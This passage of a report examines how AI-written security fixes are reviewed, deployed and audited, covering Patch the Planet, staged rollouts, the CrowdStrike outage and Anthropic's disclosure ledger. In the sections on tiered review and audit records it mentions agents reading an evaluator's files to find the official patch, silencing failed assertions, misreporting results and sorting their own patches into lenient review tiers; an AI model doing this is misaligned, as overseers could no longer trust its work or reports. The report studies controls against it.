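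OpenAI reports that it rolled back 0.53% of the fixes, which is good evidence that they rarely caused visible trouble but weak evidence that they removed the flaws. A rollback happens only when somebody notices a problem and decides to undo the change. A patch that blocked one attack and left another open would cause no visible trouble, so it would stay in place and count as a success. The rollback rate is far lower than the best agent's failure rate of about 40% on PatchBench, but the two aren't directly comparable, because the rollback rate leaves out such patches and PatchBench was built from difficult flaws.

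Atlassian, which makes project management software, has engineers review an agent's fixes and decide whether to merge them. Its system groups suitable tickets, and the agent makes the change, runs the checks and opens a pull request. One team resolved more than 120 vulnerabilities in three months and merged more than 55 of the agent's pull requests. Atlassian does not say how many pull requests its engineers rejected.

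Other accounts do not specify who approves a fix. The financial company Ramp announced that it had fixed about 100 security issues in six days "with 0 humans". According to the newsletter tl;dr sec, one agent writes a test that passes only if the flaw is gone, and another writes a patch to pass it. Separating the test from the patch is sensible, but the newsletter's summary does not mention who merged the fixes. Cursor's Anybump automation opens a pull request for a dependency update once the tests pass. Cursor calls the gradual release after the merge its "final safety gate", but does not specify who merges the update.

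### Patch the Planet

OpenAI and Trail of Bits took a more labour-intensive approach in Patch the Planet, launched in June 2026. Each engagement starts with a conversation about what the maintainers need. Engineers then use OpenAI's models to look for flaws. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), the engineers reproduce the evidence, compare the finding with the project's documentation, remove duplicates and reassess the severity before sending anything to a maintainer. They also prepare patches in the form the maintainers prefer, and the maintainers decide which to use.

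The engineers' review is a real check on a finding because they are independent of the model that proposed it. They are less independent of the patches, which they developed with the model's help. The maintainer is normally the independent reviewer of a patch.

In the first week, Trail of Bits counted 64 pull requests and 51 issues (written reports with no code attached) across 19 projects. Maintainers had merged 37 of the pull requests, or 58%, and closed 19 of the issues with a fix. According to the item-by-item list in Trail of Bits (2026), maintainers had written nine of the 37 merged pull requests themselves in response to the engineers' reports, eight of them at the web library aiohttp. Excluding those nine, maintainers had accepted 28 of 55, or 51%.

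The other 27 were still open and had not necessarily been rejected. The list has no category for pull requests that a maintainer closed without merging, so the total omits any refusals. For example, the list shows no merged pull request for the web server freenginx, although five issues there were fixed. This fits the account that its maintainers preferred their own code in at least one case. The Go programming language project asked for issues, not patches, and all 18 of its issues were still open.

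Some of the accepted changes added tests, automatic scanning or features that maintainers had wanted for a while, rather than fixing security flaws. Trail of Bits thought these additions might be its best contributions. A maintainer might well accept a useful feature more readily than a delicate security fix, so the 58% is not an acceptance rate for AI-written security patches.

A later, undated tally in Trail of Bits' *From the maintainers* covers 72 codebases and 2,055 reported issues. The engineers had written 679 patches, of which maintainers had merged 472 (70%) and left 207 open. Those two groups account for all 679, so this tally also has no category for patches that maintainers refused. The other 1,376 issues, two-thirds of the total, had no patch. Even with a security firm's research staff and the latest models, writing acceptable fixes seems to take much longer than finding flaws.

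The page also includes praise from maintainers. One wrote that the patches worked and "only needed minor tweaks on our side", which suggests that somebody had read them closely enough to change them. But Trail of Bits chose which comments to include. The programme also often left the repair to the people who knew the code, which is more persuasive than the praise. At aiohttp, the maintainers wrote and merged all eight fixes within hours. When the programme's researchers found a critical flaw in PHP, PHP's maintainers led the work on the fixes and release, according to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* update of 21 October.

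### How many changes does nobody read?

There is little public data on how often teams accept AI-written fixes unread. The largest available figure comes from Help Net Security's *OpenAI wants AI to fix vulnerabilities, not just find them* (2026), which reports that Codex Security scanned more than 30 million commits between March and June 2026, and that OpenAI's software automatically judged more than 500,000 of its findings to have been fixed. That figure may include both AI-written fixes and others, and it doesn't show who reviewed them.

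A platform records who approved a change and when, but not whether that person read it. A company could use these records to count the AI-written changes it merged without human approval. It could also count approvals that came too quickly, such as one given ten seconds after a 300-line patch appeared. This second count would be rough, because a reviewer might have read the patch earlier in another program. Neither count seems to be public for security fixes.

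### Should approval depend on risk?

If people cannot read every change carefully, it makes sense to spend their time where a mistake would do the most harm. One possible arrangement has three tiers.

| Type of change | Possible approval rule | How the rule could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Dependency update to the nearest patched version | Automatic merge after the tests pass | The new version contains malicious code, or changes something the tests do not cover |
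| Local bug fix, such as a missing length check | One reviewer, and a test by someone other than the patch's author | The patch protects only the place where the program crashed |
| Change to authentication or cryptography | Two reviewers, including an owner of that code | The change is in a file that nobody recognised as sensitive |

Suppose a team receives 100 fixes a week: 60 dependency updates, 30 local fixes and 10 sensitive changes. At 20 minutes each, reviewing them all takes about 33 hours. Merging the dependency updates automatically would free 20 of those hours, or two more hours for each sensitive change. With that time, a reviewer could trace a flaw to its cause instead of only reading the changed lines.

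The Open Source Security Foundation's guide gives some support to this approach. Wheeler advises developers not to assume AI can correctly fix every vulnerability, and to plan for patches that cover only a special case, add a new flaw or break something. He compares AI systems to junior developers, who can write plenty of simple code but struggle with complex situations and local context. A team could reasonably let AI draft local repairs and have people review them lightly. For complex flaws, the guide reports 1Password's argument that reviewers may spend most of their time rejecting bad patches. On that view, having a person write the fix would be more useful than adding a third reviewer. Wheeler limits his warning to the models of 2026 and notes that not everyone can use the best ones.

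Tiered review depends on someone putting each change in the right tier. In the example, if 5% of the 60 dependency updates belonged in the top tier, three sensitive changes a week would enter the code unread. That is nearly a quarter of all the sensitive changes, even though 95% of the dependency updates were sorted correctly.

The size of a change is a poor guide to how much review it needs. In 2006, a developer for the Linux distribution Debian removed a couple of lines from its copy of OpenSSL, a cryptography library, because a memory-checking tool had flagged them. The change looked like tidying up, but the lines had supplied most of the randomness for new encryption keys. For almost two years, Debian systems generated keys from such a small set of possibilities that an attacker could try them all.

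A fix's title can be just as misleading. One fix that maintainers merged in Patch the Planet stopped go-jose, a library that checks digitally signed messages, from stripping spaces out of text before interpreting it. Removing the spaces could create header fields that were not in the original. Because the change sounds cosmetic, a sorting rule based on the description might have sent it to the middle tier.

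Tiers can also favor the wrong fix. In the chat server, a guard on the login route changes one small part of the program, while the proper repair changes a function that every message passes through. If local changes needed less review, the weaker patch would be easier to approve. AI agents already tend to patch the place where a program crashed, and an agent that learned from which patches were approved quickly would have even more reason to do so.

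An attacker who takes over a popular package can publish a malicious version, and automatically merging dependency updates would install it quickly. GitHub's announcement suggests having an agent go back to the last safe version if a dependency turns out to contain malware. Waiting a few days before merging gives other people time to notice a bad release, but if the update is a security fix, the wait also leaves a publicly known flaw open.

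Tiers can still be useful, but an agent that classifies its own patches chooses how closely anyone will look at them. The rules for sorting patches should therefore be in the platform's settings, where the agent cannot edit them. Code owners can review changes to the obviously sensitive files, the tests and the rules. A separate model could read the remaining changes and be allowed to move a patch to a stricter tier, but never to a more lenient one. The team could then have someone read a random sample of the patches that merged automatically. In the example, reading six of the 60 dependency updates each week would take about two hours, and after a few months the team would have a fair idea of how many had been in the wrong tier.

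## How is a fix deployed without causing new failures?

A merged fix protects users only once it is running on the affected machines. The project has to publish a release that contains the fix, and often has to adapt the fix for older versions it still supports. Each deployer then has to install the release, restart whatever uses it, and check that local settings don't preserve the old behaviour. Any of these steps can go wrong, and a fix that works as intended can still break something else.

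### Between the code and the machine

A release is the packaged program that a project builds from its source code. The build may use compiler settings or library versions that the developers didn't test, so the package needs testing as well as the code. The release containing a fix may also take a while to appear, as with most of the fixes in the MDASH pilot.

A machine can have the patched files and still be vulnerable without anyone noticing. Some fixes add a safer setting but leave it switched off to avoid disrupting existing users. A running program also usually keeps the old copy of a library in memory until someone restarts it.

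Some systems never get the fix. Log4Shell, a critical flaw in the Java logging library Log4j, became public in December 2021, and the library's developers released fixes that month. In 2026 Orca Security, which sells cloud-security software, reported that 46% of organisations were still exposed to Log4Shell, based on data from 1,079 organisations in the United States and Europe (Williams, 2026, *Orca Security flags AI secrets & supply chain gaps*). The percentage counts organisations, not machines, so a company may be included because of one forgotten server.

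### Backport gaps

Many users stay on an older version of a program because upgrading could break their own software. To protect them, maintainers backport a fix, which means copying it from the main branch into the older versions. Roi Nisimi of Orca Security uses the term "backport gap" for a fix that is on the main branch but missing from a released version.

In an interview with Bressers (2026), *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, Nisimi described searching the public history of open-source projects for security fixes that had never reached the latest release. The most serious cases were often the easiest to find, because the developer's note on the change gave the number of a security advisory. He put his results "in the thousands", including serious vulnerabilities in popular projects. That total is rough, and a missing fix does not always mean an exploitable flaw,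 since the released version may never have contained the faulty code.

According to Nisimi, the maintainers generally knew they were fixing a vulnerability. But only they know which versions they still support, so backporting tends to be manual, and small teams put their time into features. Some projects had a label meant to start the backport automatically, but nobody applied it or it didn't work. When a fix hasn't been backported, attackers can find a description of the flaw in the project's history, and sometimes a test that triggers it, while users of the latest release believe they are up to date.

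The problem seems to be long-standing. *Understanding the Practice of Security Patch Management across Multiple Branches* (2022) covered 608 branches for older versions in 26 popular open-source projects. It counted each vulnerability once for every branch it affected, and more than 80% of these cases had no patch. A vulnerability patched on some branches but not others still adds to the 80%, so the share with no backported fix at all may be lower. Of the unpatched vulnerabilities, 47% had a CVSS score above 7. When developers did port a fix, it took them 40 days on average.

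A backport also needs its own review and tests, because the older code may differ. In the chat server's main branch, the correct fix was a length check in the function that both message routes call. If an older version has a separate copying routine for each route, adding the check to only one would leave the other vulnerable.

### Testing and releasing in stages

Suppose a company runs the chat service on 10,000 servers and is about to install the fix, which rejects any message over 64 bytes. The developers don't know that an old version of the phone app sends 70-byte login messages. These messages violate the documentation, but the logins have worked because the six extra bytes happened to land in unused memory. Although the fix is correct, it will reject these messages and lock those users out.

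In a pre-production test, staff install the release on copies of the working systems and run everyday tasks. This is a good way to catch an installer that fails, a service that doesn't restart, or a conflict with other software on the same machine. It would catch the login problem only if the test included the old app.

In a staged rollout, the company might update 100 servers first, then 1,000, then the rest, pausing after each step. Because some real users would still be running the old app, the login failures would appear in the first group and affect about 1% of the service.

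A small first group can miss a rare fault. If a fault affects one server in 1,000, a group of 100 has only about a 10% chance of including an affected server. The group would need about 3,000 servers for a 95% chance. The first servers should also resemble the others, since a fault that depends on old hardware will not show up on new machines. Pauses between groups matter because some faults take time to appear, such as a slow memory leak or an error in a job that runs once a month.

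Someone has to decide in advance which health measures to watch. The updated chat servers would not crash or slow down, so a monitor that tracked only crashes and response times would miss the problem. Login failures would reveal it, especially if the company compared the updated servers with the others at the same hour. Machines that stop reporting should also count as failures, because a crashed machine can't send an error message.

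An automatic stop halts a rollout when a measure crosses a limit, for instance when logins fail twice as often on updated servers as on others. This is useful overnight, or when a fault spreads faster than people can discuss it. But if the limit is very sensitive, random variation would keep interrupting an urgent fix. It therefore makes sense to let software stop a rollout and have a person decide whether to resume it.

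All of these measures look for regressions. Like a low rollback rate, healthy servers are weak evidence that the vulnerability is gone.

### Rolling back and temporary protection

Rolling back to the previous version is usually the safest response when an ordinary feature causes trouble, but rolling back a security fix restores the flaw. The danger is also greater than it was before the release, because attackers can compare the two versions to find what changed. According to *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), Google reported in November 2026 that attackers were using language models to work backwards from patches to the vulnerabilities.

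Rollback may not be possible. An update might convert a database to a format that the old version can't read, or leave a machine unable to start. Developers can instead release a corrected version, though that takes longer and needs its own testing.

A temporary mitigation reduces the risk from an open flaw before the fix arrives or after a rollback. Staff might switch off the vulnerable feature, restrict who can reach it, or filter out the attack. The chat company could block messages over 100 bytes before they reach its servers. That would stop the 200-byte proof of concept and let the old app log in, but messages of 65 to 100 bytes would still overflow the buffer. An attacker might be able to exploit the flaw with a message that short, so the filter only reduces the risk while the company writes a fix that also works with the old app.

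Mitigations need checking as carefully as patches, particularly when they come from strangers. In October 2026, an exploit for PHP, which runs a large share of the world's websites, leaked before the fix was available. Checkmarx's *PHP2Noise* (2026) reports that within hours people published alleged proofs of concept and fake safety advice. An administrator who followed that advice might have postponed the real update.

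### Retesting the live system

The last step is to repeat the original attack on the live system, or a harmless version if the real attack would cause a crash. Like any replay, this tests only one attack, but it catches problems that earlier tests could not, such as a server that the rollout skipped, a program that nobody restarted, or a setting that disables the fix.

Checking the version number is easier than retesting but less reliable. CyberDefenders' *Backporting* gives the example of CVE-2014-3670, a flaw in how PHP read the data attached to photographs. Red Hat Enterprise Linux 6 received the fix as a backport to PHP 5.3, so the version number did not change. A scanner that reads only the number reports a patched machine as vulnerable. More dangerously, a scanner that reads the number from the files on disk can report a machine as fixed while the old program is still running in memory.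 The deployment record should therefore include the retest result as well as the installed version.

### The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024

The security company CrowdStrike shows the risk of letting one kind of update skip the stages that others go through. Its Falcon sensor monitors computers for signs of attack and runs partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole machine.

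According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), new versions of its sensor went first to the company's own computers, then to early adopters, then to everyone. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. To respond quickly to new attack methods, the company also sent out small data files specifying what suspicious behaviour the sensor should look for. These files went to all customers without a staged rollout, and TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* reports that they had not gone through the same tests and reviews as the software.

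On 19 July 2024, one of these files crashed Windows computers around the world. CrowdStrike released it at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that it affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to organisations that run critical services.

Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet received it but did not repair the others. As GeekWire reported, staff had to start each crashed machine in safe mode, a minimal version of Windows, and delete the file. By 29 July, ten days later, about 99% of the usual number of sensors were back online.

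CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the fault was a mismatch between the definition of one type of rule, which listed 21 inputs, and the sensor, which supplied only 20. Nobody noticed for months because the tests and the first few files allowed any value for the 21st input, so the sensor never had to read it. The July file required a specific value, so the sensor read memory past the end of its list and crashed the machine. A program that checked the files before release missed the error because it was also designed for 21 inputs.

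CrowdStrike had let the file through partly because four earlier ones had worked. That was weak evidence that the new file was safe, since none of the earlier ones had used the 21st input. A staged rollout limits the damage even if nobody foresees the fault. If the first group had contained 1% of the affected machines and CrowdStrike had stopped the release when they crashed, about 85,000 machines would have failed instead of 8.5 million.

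Afterwards, CrowdStrike corrected the count and made the sensor check the length of the list before reading from it. It began testing every new file, and testing each input with specific values. New files now go to a small trial group and then to larger and larger ones, with a pause to collect data after each step and a rollback if something goes wrong. Customers can choose when and where to receive them. The company also hired two outside firms to review the sensor's code. These changes are sensible, but the description of them comes from CrowdStrike's own account, written within three weeks of the failure, when some were still in progress.

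### The pressure of 2026

Staged rollouts take time, and deployers now have far more fixes to install. On 13 October 2026, Microsoft released fixes for more than 1,400 vulnerabilities (Krebs, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*, 2026). September's total of nearly 1,000 was already about ten times the usual number. In all of 2020, its busiest year until then, Microsoft fixed 1,261. More than 1,200 further fixes followed in November (The Straits Times, *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say*, 2026).

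Microsoft credits language models with finding so many flaws, but its customers still have to make sure the updates don't interfere with their other software. Testing each of October's fixes for just ten minutes would take more than 230 hours, so staff have to test many of them together. If one fix in a large update breaks something and staff remove the whole update, they reopen every flaw it had closed.

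Yuval Itzchakov of the security company A Security told Reuters that emergency patches often go into core systems within hours, without full testing. He thinks the speed and scale of these changes themselves cause failures. A run of outages in November 2026 seemed to support his view, but the causes given at the time were mixed.

| Date | Organisation | Stated cause | Known link to security patching |
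|---|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft | A server upgrade failed because of a hidden defect in an earlier network fix | Unclear, because Microsoft did not give the purpose of the fix |
| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration | A malfunction in its network | None given |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | A software bug that affected internal hardware systems | None given |
| 17 November | Apple | An internal update | None given |
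| 17 November | National Security Agency (NSA) | Scheduled routine maintenance, according to the agency | The director of national intelligence blamed patching |

The NSA outage is the one most clearly linked to patching. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Fox News that patching after the PHP alert in October had caused some systems to "not come back up", including at the NSA. His account and the agency's may both be true, since organisations often install patches during scheduled maintenance. Grantham-Philips and colleagues also report that the PHP work led to some limited outages and delays elsewhere.

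The government and the companies said they had no evidence that the outages were related or that a cyberattack had caused them, and Microsoft said that AI had not caused its own. The Straits Times quotes experts and officials who considered hurried patching a likely major factor, but except in the NSA case, they were describing a general pressure rather than a finding about a particular outage.

The Microsoft outage shows a limit of staged deployment, even if the original fix had nothing to do with security. The company had begun deploying the fix over the summer, and the defect stayed hidden for months until later changes to the servers exposed it. A pause of a day or a week between stages would not have revealed it. For faults like this, a deployer has to rely on testing later changes together with earlier ones, and on recovering quickly.

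### Deploy now or wait?

A simple calculation shows when it is worth delaying a fix to test it or to hear about other people's problems with it. Suppose, for illustration, that deploying today has a 2% chance of breaking something, which would do 100 units of harm. Waiting seven days cuts the chance to 0.5%, but on each of those days an attacker might exploit the flaw and do 1,000 units of harm.

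expected cost of waiting = 0.5% × 100 + 7 × daily risk × 1,000

| Daily risk of exploitation | Deploy now | Wait seven days | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2 | 0.5 + 7 = 7.5 | Deploy now |
| About 0.021% | 2 | 0.5 + 1.5 = 2 | Equal |
| 0.01% | 2 | 0.5 + 0.7 = 1.2 | Wait |

The break-even point is about 0.021% a day, or 0.15% over the week. The data suggest that most flaws fall below it. Of the 100,000 vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026 by mid-November, attackers are known to have exploited 1,363, or about 1.4%. Even if they had exploited all 1,363 during the seven-day wait, the average risk to a particular organisation would reach 0.15% only if each exploited flaw had an 11% chance of being used against that organisation. The proportion is lower still for Microsoft. Krebs reports more than 4,000 fixes this year but only 26 Microsoft flaws newly listed in the US government's catalogue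 of known exploited vulnerabilities. Neither count of exploited flaws includes undetected attacks.

The average is a poor guide to the flaws that attackers do use, because attacks on those may start very quickly. In a thread that Menon reposted, the cybersecurity writer Nicole Perlroth puts the mean time to exploit a vulnerability at minus seven days, meaning that attacks typically begin before a fix exists. She cites no source, and the average can cover only flaws that somebody exploited. Only one of the roughly 1,400 flaws that Microsoft fixed in October was already under attack, and a week's delay would have been hard to justify for that one. Tyler Reguly of the security company Fortra advises teams to patch the 26 catalogued flaws first, which seems right, although a flaw enters the catalogue only after someone has been attacked.

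Large updates also change the result. If one update fixes ten unrelated flaws, each with a daily risk of 0.01%, the combined daily risk is about 0.1%, and deploying now becomes better than waiting. The 2% chance of breaking something would also rise with a larger update, but probably not tenfold if the fixes have been tested together.

The cost of an outage matters just as much. An outage at a hospital or an air traffic network might cost as much as a break-in. If each costs 1,000, deploying now has an expected cost of 20 and waiting has an expected cost of 12, even at the higher risk of 0.1% a day.

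The risk of a malicious release is another reason to wait before deploying third-party libraries. Datadog's *State of DevSecOps* found that half of organisations use libraries within a day of release. If one release in 1,000 were malicious and an infection caused a loss of 1,000, the expected loss from deploying at once would rise from 2 to 3. That would raise the break-even point to about 0.036% a day, if someone else discovered the malicious release during the week. The benefit of waiting often depends on other people deploying first, because if everyone waited and nobody tested, they would all meet the same faults a week later.

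A deployer can often do better than either choice in the table. If one day of staged rollout revealed as many faults as a week of waiting, the expected cost at a daily risk of 0.1% would be about 1.5 (0.5 for breakage and 1 for exploitation), compared with 2 for deploying everywhere at once. A mitigation that blocked 90% of attacks would reduce the daily risk to 0.01%, so the expected cost of a full week of testing would be 1.2, plus the cost of any disruption the mitigation caused.

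## What can an auditor verify afterwards?

An auditor usually looks at a fix months after it went live. By then the people involved have forgotten the details, and the agent that wrote the patch may be running on a different model. The auditor has to rely on whatever records the company kept and any tests that still work.

### An assurance case for one fix

An assurance case is a written argument that a claim is true, broken into smaller claims with evidence for each. Suppose the chat company has released version 5.2 of its server, which stops the buffer overflow and still lets the old phone app log in. The company claims that this release removed the flaw from all 10,000 servers without breaking normal use. This claim is true only if four smaller claims are true.

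| Smaller claim | Record that the step happened | Evidence that it was done well |
|---|---|---|
| The team fixed the right flaw | A triage ticket | A proof of concept that still crashes the old version, and a written explanation of the cause |
| The fix is correct | Test results and a named reviewer's approval | Tests by someone other than the author that fail without the patch and pass with it; the reviewer's notes on both message routes |
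| The reviewed version is the deployed version | A build record and a deployment log | Matching fingerprints, from the approved code to the file on the server |
| The live servers resist the attack | A dated retest report | The raw output, and a new retest on servers that the auditor picks |

The auditor can rerun or recalculate most of the evidence in the last column. But no later check can establish how carefully a reviewer read the code before approving it. The reviewer's notes help a little, especially if they mention something that a person could have learned only by tracing the flaw.

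The case also depends on the list of servers being complete. If the company left a machine off the list, both the deployment log and the retest report will probably omit it, and the two records will still agree.

### From the approved code to the running program

Records can support the third claim almost conclusively because it is about whether two things are identical. Git, the system most developers use to store code, identifies each commit by a hash, a short value calculated from the commit's contents and the previous commit's hash. If anyone alters an old commit, its hash changes, and so does the hash of every commit after it.

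A developer can also sign a commit with a private key. A valid signature shows that someone with access to the key signed exactly that code, but not who wrote it. An agent working on a developer's laptop may be able to use the developer's key. When GitHub squashes several commits into one during a merge, it signs the result with its own key, so the signature may belong to neither the author nor the reviewer.

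The platform's review log shows which account approved which commit. The auditor should compare the approved code with the merged code. The auditor should also ask for the history of the branch rules, because an administrator could switch off a rule, merge a change and switch the rule back on.

An auditor can also check the build using attestations, which are signed records of how a piece of software was built, tested or reviewed. In-toto, an open-source project, defines a common format for these records, each of which contains a file's hash and a claim about that file. A software project can also publish a signed list of the steps each release must go through and the keys that may sign for each step. Verification fails if a step is missing or was signed with the wrong key.

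SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a framework from the Open Source Security Foundation, grades how trustworthy a build record is. At the first build level, the record only has to exist. At the second, a hosted build service has to sign it. At the third, the service also has to isolate builds from one another and keep the signing key out of reach of the build steps, so that a developer or agent who controls the build script can't forge the record.

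For the chat server, the auditor would hash the program on one machine, find the attestation for that hash, check the build service's signature, and look up the attested source commit in the review log. If everything matches, the machine holds a program built from the code the reviewer approved. The auditor must still confirm that the server restarted after the update.

The 2024 backdoor in XZ Utils, a widely used compression library, shows why this chain matters. The release packages contained a script that set up the backdoor and was missing from the project's public source code. Reviewing the public code would not have revealed the script, but an attestation tying the packages to that code could have exposed the mismatch. However, the attacker was a maintainer and could have avoided the mismatch by adding the script to the public code as well.

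### Records of the model, prompt and tools

An auditor can ask a human developer why they wrote a patch the way they did. For an AI-written patch, the nearest substitute is a record of the model version, its settings, the prompt, the files the agent read, the commands it ran and any edits a person made afterwards. SLSA's build levels do not require this record, but an organisation can define its own in-toto statement to hold it.

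The record is more useful for tracing patches than for reproducing them exactly, which is rarely possible because a model's output varies and vendors retire old versions. If a company discovers that one model version tends to silence failed assertions, it can use the record to list every fix from that version and review them again. The record can also expose cheating, as when the agent tested by Le and colleagues read the evaluator's files and found the official patch.

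The software that runs the agent's tools should write this log. A summary written by the agent is much weaker evidence, because the agent may leave out a failed command or misreport a result.

Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, the company labels the candidate patches it sends to maintainers by provenance, meaning where they came from. This is a limited record, and the label may disappear if a maintainer rewrites the patch. A fuller record would be hard to publish because prompts and logs can contain exploits or customer data. A company can still commit to a document's contents without revealing them, as Anthropic does with its findings.

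### How Anthropic's ledger works

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) called it a big problem that Anthropic refused to release details and just said "trust us". Anthropic's disclosure ledger, launched about two weeks before he wrote, partly solves this problem.

For each finding it has reported or plans to report, Anthropic writes a document and publishes its SHA-3-512 hash in a ledger. Nobody can work backwards from the hash to the document, and finding a second document with the same hash is practically impossible. According to Anthropic (2026), the document includes the project, the affected version, the location of the flaw, a description, the steps to reproduce it, the severity ratings and a hash of the proof of concept. Anthropic publishes the document once the disclosure window closes, and anyone can then recalculate the hash and compare it with the one in the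 ledger. The layout is fixed down to the order of the fields, because a single extra space would produce a different hash.

The hash prevents Anthropic from rewriting a finding later without anyone noticing. For example, Anthropic can't turn a vague suspicion into an exact diagnosis once a maintainer has worked out the cause, or lower Claude's original severity rating to match the maintainer's. If an outside firm revises its rating, the published page shows both the sealed rating and the new one. Attackers learn nothing useful from the hash.

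The dates are less reliable. The "date committed" comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the hash was calculated or published. An outsider can be sure only that a commitment existed by the time somebody independent saved a copy of the ledger. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) found that the ledger had received only two bulk updates by September and that its reveal dates did not match the days on which findings actually appeared. Sending each new hash to an independent public timestamping service would be a cheap way to prove that the commitment existed by a given date.

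The hash also can't show whether a finding is true, since a false alarm can be hashed too. The ledger has 7,349 entries, against almost 38,000 candidates, so it doesn't cover everything Claude found. The sealed document describes the flaw but not the repair. In the chat server's assurance case, an entry like this would support the claim that the team fixed the right flaw, but the other three claims would need different evidence.

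### Corrections and withdrawals

Anthropic promises never to remove a hash. If it publishes the wrong advisory number, the number stays visible with a line through it, and a wrong patch date stays in the finding's timeline as a correction. This is good practice because a reader who relied on the old information can see what changed.

Withdrawn entries are harder to interpret. Anthropic may withdraw one because the finding was wrong, because somebody already knew about the bug, or because an edit to the details produced a new hash and a new entry. If this happens before the finding is revealed, the public sees only the old hash and its date. VulnCheck counted 419 withdrawn entries on 2 November, and outsiders cannot tell how many of the unrevealed ones were false alarms and how many were replaced after a minor edit. Anthropic could publish a one-word reason for each withdrawal without revealing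 anything useful to an attacker.

Anthropic can also take down a finding that it has already revealed. It then withholds the report and the sealed document, so only people who saved a copy can still check the hash.

The totals can be inconsistent even when the entries are sealed. In September, Garrity found 82 CVEs in the main ledger but 70 in the separate CVE list, and 77 GitHub advisories in the main ledger but 49 in the separate advisory list. Readers can use the checksum Anthropic publishes with each update to confirm that the figures on the page match the underlying data, but not that the data are correct.

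Still, Garrity could find these discrepancies because the ledger was public. He also used its dates to identify 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. Outsiders will soon wait less for such details. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the disclosure window from 90 days to 30 days for high- and critical-severity flaws and 45 days for the rest, starting with flaws reported on or after 1 January 2027.

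### What the main rules require

Standards and laws decide which records many companies have to keep, and who has to be independent of whom.

| Rule | Who follows it | Independence | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCI DSS 4.0.1 | Organisations that handle payment card data | A person who reviews code cannot be its author; penetration testers need organisational independence | Authorised parties approve each change to a production system |
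| NIST's Secure Software Development Framework 1.1 | Software producers that adopt it | Peer review is one recommended option | The organisation sets its own rules |
| SOC 2 | Service companies that commission a report | The auditor is independent of the company; the criteria set no fixed rule for code reviewers | The company must authorise, test and approve changes |
| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | Banks, insurers and other financial firms | Testers must be independent, whether internal or external | Authorities validate the scope of a threat-led test |
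| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of software and connected devices sold in the EU | Some higher-risk products need an outside assessment | The manufacturer declares that the product complies |

PCI DSS is the most specific about code. The Payment Card Industry Security Standards Council (PCI SSC), founded by the large card companies, publishes the standard. WithPCI's *6.2.3.1 If manual code reviews are performed* reproduces the rule that reviewers must know secure coding and must not have written the code, and that management must approve the result before release. The approving manager can be anyone with formal responsibility for releases who neither wrote nor reviewed the code, so a manual review involves three people.

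According to WithPCI's *Requirement 6.5.1*, changes to production systems need a stated reason, an assessment of their security impact, a documented approval, testing, and a procedure for recovering from failure. Under PCI SSC's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), assessors pick recent changes and trace each one to its documentation of these items. The standard also separates development roles from production roles, so that only reviewed and approved changes go live. A small organisation may let one person do both jobs with separate accounts and extra controls, so an auditor there should check how many people use the accounts in the log.

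SOC 2 reports follow criteria from the American Institute of CPAs, the US accountants' professional body. A Type 1 report covers the design of a company's controls on one date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period. But the company chooses the controls, so a firm where a person reads every fix and a firm where software approves most fixes can both get a clean report. A customer therefore has to read the description of the controls as well as the auditor's opinion.

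DORA has applied since January 2025. It requires financial firms selected by authorities to undergo a threat-led penetration test, which copies the methods of known attackers, at least every three years in most cases. A firm that uses its own testers must bring in outside testers for every third test, and the largest banks must always use outside testers. Afterwards the authority issues an attestation that the test followed the rules. The attestation does not confirm that the firm fixed what the testers found, although the firm must also give the authority its repair plans.

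The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties began on 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. Most flaws that AI models find will never trigger this duty, because nobody has exploited them. TNW's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) reports that open-source stewards, the organisations that support open-source projects, also have reporting duties but are exempt from penalties. Most of the Act's other requirements, including regular security testing and repair of vulnerabilities without delay, apply from December 2027.

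### Can a model count as the second reviewer?

Under PCI DSS, a model can review code, but only as an automated tool. The requirement that someone other than the code's author review it applies if the company performs manual reviews, and the accompanying guidance allows manual reviews, automated reviews or both. Oddly, this means that a company that replaces its human reviewers with a model no longer has to meet the rules on who reviews the code and on management approval of their work. It still needs a documented approval for each production change.

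The text also leaves open who the author is when a model writes the patch. If the model is the author, the developer who asked for the patch could count as the other individual. It is more cautious to treat this developer as the author, because the developer chose the task, supplied the description of the flaw and may share any misunderstanding in it. A colleague should then review the patch.

For penetration tests, WithPCI's *11.4.3 External penetration testing is performed* calls for a qualified internal resource or outside party with organisational independence. Guidance that the PCI Security Standards Council published in 2017 describes penetration testing as a manual process that may include automated tools, which suggests that "resource" does not mean software alone. An AI agent would probably be acceptable if a separate, qualified team ran it, but it would not be if the people who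 built the system ran it, because organisational independence depends on who runs the tool.

The council has answered the question directly only for assessors, who check whether a company complies. PCI SSC's *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in PCI Assessments* (2025) states that "AI cannot assume the role of an assessor". A model may examine documents, logs and source code, but it may not decide whether the company has met a requirement, and it may not authorise a report's release. If the company uses its own AI to monitor compliance, the assessor can't rely on that tool's conclusions. As of July 2026, none of the titles in PCI SSC's *All FAQs* mentioned AI.

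*PCI SSC calls for human approval of AI agent actions* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a later supplement in which the council asks for human approval when an agent's actions involve cardholder data. The council's supplements are advice and do not change the standard. Also, a security fix may never touch card data directly, so the supplement doesn't settle who has to approve one.

The other texts vary:

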